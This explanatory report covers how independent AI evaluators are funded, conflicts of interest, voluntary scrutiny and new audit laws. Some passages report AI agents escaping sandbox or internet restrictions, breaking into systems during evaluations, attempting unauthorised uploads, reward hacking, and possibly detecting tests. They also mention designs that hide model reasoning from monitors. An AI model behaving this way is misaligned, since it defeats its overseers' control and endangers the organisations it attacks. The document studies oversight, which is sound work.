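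### Gifts from people who work at AI companies

METR tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it had been open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees below executive rank at AI developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would like to see more accountability. Engineers who are worried about their employer have reason to support outside audits, and the company can't end their gifts by cancelling a contract. But much of their wealth may be in the company's shares, so if many donors come from one developer, the monitor's income will tend to rise and fall with that developer's value.

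A limit based on rank is easy to apply, but rank is a poor measure of a donor's financial interest, since an early engineer may own more shares than a recently hired executive. METR's ban avoids this problem, but it also turns away some of the people who know and care most about the subject.

The difference between the two rules made more sense when AVERI began. In January 2026, Brundage called it a think tank and said it was not interested in conducting audits itself. It has since audited Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the audit and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. Now that AVERI also judges individual companies, it has the same reason as METR to refuse their employees' money.

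### Fees and research grants from developers

Some evaluators accept payment from the companies they assess. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, OpenAI's terms offer outside assessors either money or subsidised computing, and neither depends on whether the results are favourable. Such a rule prevents direct payment for a favourable result, but an assessor may still worry about losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" For example, an assessor that earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from one developer, would lose 60% of its income if that developer didn't renew.

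Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that, according to studies of financial auditing, such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that managers like, even without outright fraud.

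Epoch AI does paid work for developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It publishes a list of this work, but does not disclose the fees and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant, so that its donors do not subsidise companies, and spends any profit mainly on public research. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

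The best-known dispute about this work concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch developed with OpenAI's money. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score on the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted that the organisation should have been more open.

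OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but the main problem was that it had access to material its competitors lacked, and readers who compared the scores did not know this. Epoch has since committed to disclosing its sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, which addresses the secrecy. OpenAI remains a client, and in 2026 Epoch worked for it on an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems.

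Universities take company money too. In *Wellbeing research grants*, Anthropic offers to pay clinicians, psychologists and others to build what it calls independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and gives applicants its own guidance on what makes such an evaluation rigorous. Anthropic also has a partnership with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute to study the economic effects of AI. A professor with a permanent post can survive losing a grant more easily than a small nonprofit can survive losing its main client. But the grant may pay for doctoral students and computing, and the company has chosen the subject. A researcher who wants to study that company's own conduct would need another source of money.

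### Governments, insurers and investors

Government money avoids dependence on developers but may bring secrecy. Epoch has advised the EU's AI Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it says it cannot always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics. A government that wants its own AI industry to grow may also be reluctant to pay for monitoring that could produce bad news.

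Insurers have a better reason to want accurate findings, because they may have to pay for the harm if they rely on a falsely reassuring report. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. Brundage said the company sees auditing as a way to check whether AI developers follow the standards it is writing. Insurers could also charge lower premiums to developers that pass an assessment.

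However, an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. Koivula and Tlaie point out that harm from AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once, which makes it harder to insure than car accidents. They think insurers would put enough pressure on developers only if liability law made developers responsible for the harm. The field is also small enough that insurers and monitors share people. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board and used to be METR's chief operating officer.

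Investors fund monitoring through companies such as Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Vals announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about thirty during the year. Its investors will expect a return, so it needs customers who will pay for tests. A nonprofit can study a risk even if no customer is interested in it.

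### Free access, company shares and job offers

A monitor that refuses a developer's money may still accept valuable help from it. AVERI accepts credits for using the models of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR, which used free OpenAI credits for the Hugging Face inquiry, has acknowledged that free access gives it conflicting incentives. Several developers let METR use their models for research even when it is not evaluating those models.

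Accepting free access to a developer's models is easier to defend than accepting a fee from the developer, because a tester cannot spend access on salaries, and paying for it would only transfer donors' money to the developer. However, the developer can still withdraw free access after a harsh report. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models are supposed to give outside evaluators free access, which makes it less of a favour. A standard allowance for every qualified tester would do the same.

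The monitors' staff may have interests in the companies too. METR has said it must compete with frontier developers' pay because it needs to hire people who might otherwise work for them. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. People with these skills often come from an AI company and may later join another. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their company shares until some time after leaving. An evaluator with $2 million of such shares would lose $100,000 if an unfavourable report lowered the price by 5%.

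The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, is meant to reveal conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the 19-page standard leaves large gaps. Under AEF-1, an evaluator has to state whether anyone on the team "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. This leaves out people who have just left such a company or are about to join one. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

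Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company in November, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt, who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and was listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o documentation, later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of that model.

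None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own published disclosures about the job discussions, so METR had told readers about a conflict that the checklist did not cover. Even so, a standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering more than it requires. A complete ban on recent employees would exclude many people who understand how developers work. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a milder rule for competing products. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a recent employee explain the systems but have others decide the conclusions.

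AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator, but not from controlling a competitor's. Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI. The companies' announcements don't indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI may have had its own interest in the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

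### The evaluators' open letter and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
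2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may request redactions only for narrow reasons and within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would continue after such a conclusion.
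5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risks, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the Gender Shades audit. Several others run or work for evaluation groups that would benefit from these terms, particularly the condition about other business, which would exclude many large consulting firms and leave more work to nonprofits. The condition can still be right, as the Enron case shows.

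On the same day, Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators from Accenture. They come from Faculty, an AI company Accenture had bought, which already tested models for several leading developers. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It expected METR and other nonprofits to pay for their own embedded work.

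Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a much larger commercial partnership with Accenture. The companies formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. They also agreed to invest jointly in a centre for designing new Claude products.

| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the embedded work | METR, from donations | Anthropic |
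| Other ties to Anthropic | Free access to models | Joint business group, staff training and a shared product centre |
| Size | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | About 799,000 people |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | More limited rights than METR, according to CNA |

On any ordinary reading, the commercial partnership is "other significant commercial business", so Accenture does not meet the letter's first condition. Infobae reported that Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be economically and operationally independent of the company they assess, and Accenture does not seem to meet that requirement either.

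Accenture's size partly protects its independence from Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. At that minimum, even if Accenture received Anthropic's entire share, it would get $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing that sum would hurt Accenture far less than losing its only large client would hurt a small evaluator. But Accenture also expects to earn money by selling Claude to its own clients, so it would have a commercial reason to avoid damaging Claude's reputation even if a foundation paid for the evaluation.

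The arrangement may still help Anthropic find faults, since Accenture knows how large businesses use AI. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* noted that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can also bring in other evaluators. But because Anthropic pays Accenture, the public has less reason to trust Accenture's reassurances. METR is more financially independent, although Anthropic still chose METR and can end its access.

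### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a single AI Assessment Fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. They consider this comparable to the audit fees of large American companies. Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million, about eleven times the contributions METR received in 2024, and the fund would grow with the industry.

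The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founding members and provide the fund's first money, and foundations could add more. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would accept only assessors with suitable experience and security, approve their methods, and replace a company's assessor after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

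A pooled fund would remove a paying client's simplest threat, because a developer that disliked a report would have no contract with the assessor to cancel. If the developer left the fund in protest, everyone would notice. Others in the field like the general idea. Brundage has mentioned pooled industry money as a way to pay for audits on a large scale, and Anthropic prefers pooled or government sources.

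But companies would still provide most of the money. Even companies that compete for customers may all prefer lenient assessors, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who appointed its managers. Each company would also have to calculate how much of its capital spending counts as general-purpose AI, and it could pay less by counting less. If membership were voluntary, a developer could decline to join and let its competitors pay. The fund also couldn't make a company admit its chosen assessor unless members had agreed in advance to accept whichever one it sent.

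## Where voluntary participation fails

Even a well-funded monitor with no ties to the industry can examine a frontier developer's internal systems only if the developer agrees. The developer can also weaken a promise when competitors get close, and influence what its employees tell evaluators. The few evaluators that companies admit have more work than they can do thoroughly.

### Companies that stay out

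Voluntary scrutiny tends to attract the companies that need it least, because a careful developer has less to hide and risks little by letting outsiders look. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index, listed in the table from highest score to lowest, roughly fit this pattern.

| Company | Published a safety framework | Answered the index's survey | Named in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
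| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No |

The last column shows only the companies that stayed in METR's pilot, because any company could have left without public notice. Two of the four companies without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), had promised in Seoul to publish one. xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of the framework's danger thresholds to release decisions, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

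The five companies that answered the survey scored 1.83 on average, and the four that did not scored 0.58. Not answering lowered a company's score, because the company lost credit on one indicator and left the reviewers with less evidence on others. But that indicator is worth only about 0.07 points if a reviewer weights the domain evenly, so most of the gap must have other causes.

In theory, buyers who are suspicious of silence can push nearly every seller to disclose, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers assume that a silent company has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by disclosing its score. The companies that remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too, and this continues until only the worst are silent.

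The argument works only if disclosure is a small burden, customers can verify it, and they notice who has disclosed nothing. None of these conditions holds well in AI. Outside evaluation takes up staff time and exposes secrets, and a business that wants a cheap model to answer customer emails may never ask whether the developer has a safety framework.

Outsiders sometimes learn about a company's models even when the company does not participate. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions a claim by the AI developer Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so others should repeat the test before relying on the claim. Even if they confirm the behaviour, the test will not show whether Alibaba's staff knew about it before release.

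Voluntary scrutiny misses many companies, but it reaches some of the most capable models in the world, because Anthropic and OpenAI both now accept embedded evaluators. That is a good defense of voluntary scrutiny for dangers that only the strongest models pose. But a less careful developer may build a model with the same abilities some months later, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

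Mistral would dispute that staying out makes a company less safe. It told Axios that it is also risky to let a few companies settle safety questions for the rest of the world "behind closed doors". That is a reasonable criticism of evaluations whose evidence the public cannot see.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

A company that pauses development bears nearly all of the loss, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose there are two developers. Each loses 3 units by pausing, and each pause makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 units to each of them. If both pause, each gains 4 and loses 3, so both end up 1 unit better off than if neither had paused. But a developer that continues while the other pauses gains 2 and loses nothing, and a developer that pauses alone ends up 1 unit worse off. Each developer therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

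Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version also put more weight on safety roadmaps and on risk reports, which METR has since reviewed. The changes gave outsiders better information about the risks but weakened Anthropic's promise about how it would respond to them.

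The new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when a pause would be hardest. If every developer made the same promise with this condition, it would bind at most one of them at a time, because only one can be well ahead of the rest, and none of them in a close race.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their commitments depend on what other developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute listed Meta with these three as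 companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

The institute's recommendations cover who makes the decision as well as what the policy promises. It asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Even an unconditional pledge would be weak if the people under the most commercial pressure decided when it applied.

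The companies have a serious argument. If a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one may build the most powerful systems first, and the world may be no safer. It is also better for a company to state its conditions honestly than to make a promise it would break under pressure, because governments may rely on that promise. But the company itself judges how close and how careless its rivals are. It has an obvious interest in finding them close and careless, and no outsider has to confirm its judgement.

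A promise by each developer to pause if the others do would remove much of the disadvantage of acting first. Many employees want the government to help arrange something like this. In July 2026, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, and 1,385 other people petitioned the US government to slow the pace of AI development, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Each company would still need to know whether the others had paused. Embedded evaluators could check that, but only at companies that admit them.

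### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator who enters a company does not know which records exist or which ones matter, and often learns this from employees. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less than the rules allow. The evaluator may then miss the problem even if the company provides every document requested.

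OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, on 1 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company began looking for a leak after a September article about its Astra model. The article described a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

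The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, a messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

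Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied.

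KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, accusing her of accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group.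 METR declined to comment.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, which makes OpenAI's account hard to test, though employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private.

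The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take the company little effort, and because clear rules protect both secrets and staff, it would help whichever account of the dismissals is true.

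The subject of the suspected leak makes the conflict harder to avoid. The three had warned inside OpenAI that new model designs could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator would need some details of such a design to judge whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning, and a competitor could use them to copy the design. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, especially when evaluators also work with its rivals.

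Events since October partly support each side. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify ending its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees, so the company now has some written rules for such contact.

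Those rules are narrow, however. Korbak called Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni's account, which thezvi quotes, gives this some support. Balesni said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

California's attorney general has also accused OpenAI of withholding information, in a lawsuit filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give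 details of all the incidents.

No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. If the figure of 80 is right, METR and Redwood Research investigated a small part of what happened. The case also suggests that legal powers do not automatically produce information. But California can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, while a nonprofit that receives an incomplete answer can only say so publicly or stop working with the company.

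### Too few evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Wang guessed that the signatories of the July petition made up 8–10% of frontier developers' employees, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. By that rough estimate, the companies have around 300 employees for each person at METR. Kevin Werbach, who directs a laboratory on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now".

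The Hugging Face inquiry shows how quickly a small team reaches its limits. Wijk and colleagues had three people on site for six days. With eight-hour days, that is 144 hours, or less than seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the work of the AI agents they used for the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The quotation appears in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which readers should bear in mind when they weigh its verdict on the company.)

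If outsiders gave each of the 80 incidents that California alleges the same 18 days of work, they would need 1,440 working days, or about six and a half years for one person.

Demand for evaluators' work has grown faster than their staff. By late November, METR had commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, an incident inquiry still to publish and a tentative plan to repeat its report on four companies. Transluce is also small, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the team six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task.

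Evaluators do not need to match a company's headcount, because they can sample its records, as financial auditors do. The number of records they need depends mainly on how common a problem is, and hardly at all on how many records the company has. If a fraction *p* of an agent's runs contain a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

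A small team can check a sample of about 300 runs, which gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. But Anthropic's first search found break-ins in only about one in 23,500 evaluation runs. An evaluator would need to examine about 70,000 runs to have the same chance of catching one. It would also have to recognise the fault on sight and trust that the company had supplied every run. Finding rare and severe faults therefore requires automatic searches or many more people.

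Donors have greatly increased METR's funding, which can help. But new staff still need training and security clearance from each company, and many of the best candidates already work for a developer.

### The Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Later in the decade, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other subjects, but faced no explicit sanctions for ignoring them.

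Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They studied several thousand chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then compared how fast plants owned by members and non-members of the programme improved.

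King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. They explained this as opportunism, in which a company joins to share the programme's good name and then does little.

The study is limited because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not record. The programme may also have improved habits at companies outside it, which would make members look worse by comparison. The study relied on emissions that plants reported themselves, and toxic emissions do not measure the risk of another disaster like Bhopal.

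The lesson partly applies to AI. Frontier developers also share a reputation, since an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. Each can sign a common statement and leave the work to others. The finding is a reason not to treat a signature on the White House accord, or membership of an industry association, as evidence of safer conduct.

Responsible Care is weaker evidence against independent monitoring. In the years King and Lenox studied, the program relied on companies' own accounts of whether they followed its codes, whereas METR has read internal records and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so one that does nothing is easier to notice. King and Lenox found that heavier polluters were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the label, but the AI companies with the lowest safety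 grades have mostly stayed away.

King and Lenox could do the study only because a law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI has no comparable record of harm or near misses across companies, so nobody can yet test whether developers that let evaluators in become safer than those that refuse.

### What voluntary arrangements achieved in 2026

Voluntary scrutiny revealed facts in 2026 that the public would otherwise probably have learned later or not at all. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests. Two of its outside testing partners had identified the incidents, but their own test configurations had contributed to them, so the incidents show a weakness in outside testing as well as its usefulness.

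Developers also stopped some of their own work, which the simple two-competitor model would not predict. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployed models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

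In September an agent in training at OpenAI got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company extended its pause to other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No American law required OpenAI to do this, and giving up a release is expensive.

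It is hard to say how much outside monitors contributed to this. OpenAI announced its first pause eight days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings on Hugging Face, so the publication cannot have prompted it, though OpenAI already knew a report was coming. The September pause followed a new incident. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop both times, because agents that attack other organisations expose the company to lawsuits and can damage its own systems.

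The pauses were also easier to accept than the ones the companies had removed from their frameworks. Each company chose what to stop and for how long, after its own agents had already done something wrong. A pause triggered by a danger threshold would have to begin before any harm, based on a test result, and might have no clear end.

OpenAI said it would resume the training it had stopped in September once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Constantin reported that the House Democrats asked Altman to wait until independent oversight exists. But none of the four tasks OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November includes approving the restart.

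## How monitoring passes into law

Only a public authority could forbid OpenAI from restarting its training until an outside assessor agreed, and monitors cannot give themselves that power. But legislators can write a monitor's methods into a statute, use its findings as evidence, move its staff into public bodies, or license it to carry out inspections that the law requires.

The safety framework went from a nonprofit's proposal to a legal duty in about two years. The team that became METR proposed the idea in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. In 2025, after the promises in Seoul, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. New York and Illinois later used the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer can no longer simply withdraw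 its framework in these states, though California's law still lets it weaken the policy if it publishes its reasons.

Researchers have also advised legislators directly. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the transparency index, was a lead writer of a 2025 report on frontier AI by a panel that California's governor convened. Senator McNerney's office says SB 813, California's new law on independent verification, implements one of the panel's main recommendations.

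People can carry methods into government too. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's successor, CAISI, still has no statute of its own. A congressional draft of June 2026 would have given it one, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. (Harris and Deb's plan to hand their interim institution to the UN would have moved a whole organisation this way.)

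### The boiler inspectors who became the TÜV

Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜV, began as a private response to exploding steam boilers. A boiler blew up at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, and the following year about twenty boiler owners in the state of Baden founded a society whose engineers regularly inspected the members' boilers. Steam users in Manchester had formed a similar association in the 1850s, and owners elsewhere in Germany soon founded their own.

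Boiler owners governed the associations and paid for the inspections, so the associations were not independent monitors as METR is. But each engineer worked for the association rather than the boiler's owner, so one annoyed owner could not easily dismiss him. Koivula and Tlaie want their common fund to protect AI assessors in much the same way.

Governments had regulated boilers before the associations existed, and Prussia already sent officials to inspect them. A Prussian law of 1872 required owners to accept regular inspections, but the authorities could exempt members of a recognised association if its own engineers inspected their boilers. Around 1900 Prussia also had the associations inspect non-members' boilers. The state delegated the technical examination but still wrote the rules, decided which associations to recognise and kept the power to act against owners. The associations took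 the name TÜV in 1938. When West Germany made regular car inspections compulsory in 1951, their engineers did much of that work.

The associations gave the state trained inspectors it could use to enforce the legal duty, but they did not create that duty. Members had a practical reason to join because a private inspection replaced the official one.

AI evaluators have a harder task than boiler engineers did. An engineer could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal working level and see whether it held. No AI test gives such a clear result, and an AI model, unlike a boiler, may be able to detect that it is being tested. A state that delegated AI inspections today would therefore have to delegate much more judgement than boiler inspections required.

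Official recognition also does not make an inspector reliable. In 2018 TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary, part of one of the modern TÜV companies, certified that a dam owned by the mining company Vale at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people. Vale had hired the certifier, whereas German boiler owners usually had to use their regional association and could not look for a more lenient one.

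### The audit rules in Illinois, California and Europe

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act.

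Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from transparency to verification, since earlier laws mostly relied on what developers wrote about themselves. But a compliance audit does not necessarily test the model. If a developer promises little in its framework and keeps those promises, the auditor may have little to object to. The act also creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These channels may also help auditors learn which records to ask for.

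The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of being sued by the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, may have more effect than the penalties.

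California has accredited AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations". He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted version instead puts an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, in charge of the scheme.

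The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit, as the bill's source. Fathom is also one of AVERI's funders, so it helped to design a market that AVERI might enter. Accreditation needs public money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register in that year's version of the bill would cost $5–10 million a year. That version also let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

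Europe's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or unless they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it means the shortage can excuse a developer from outside scrutiny.

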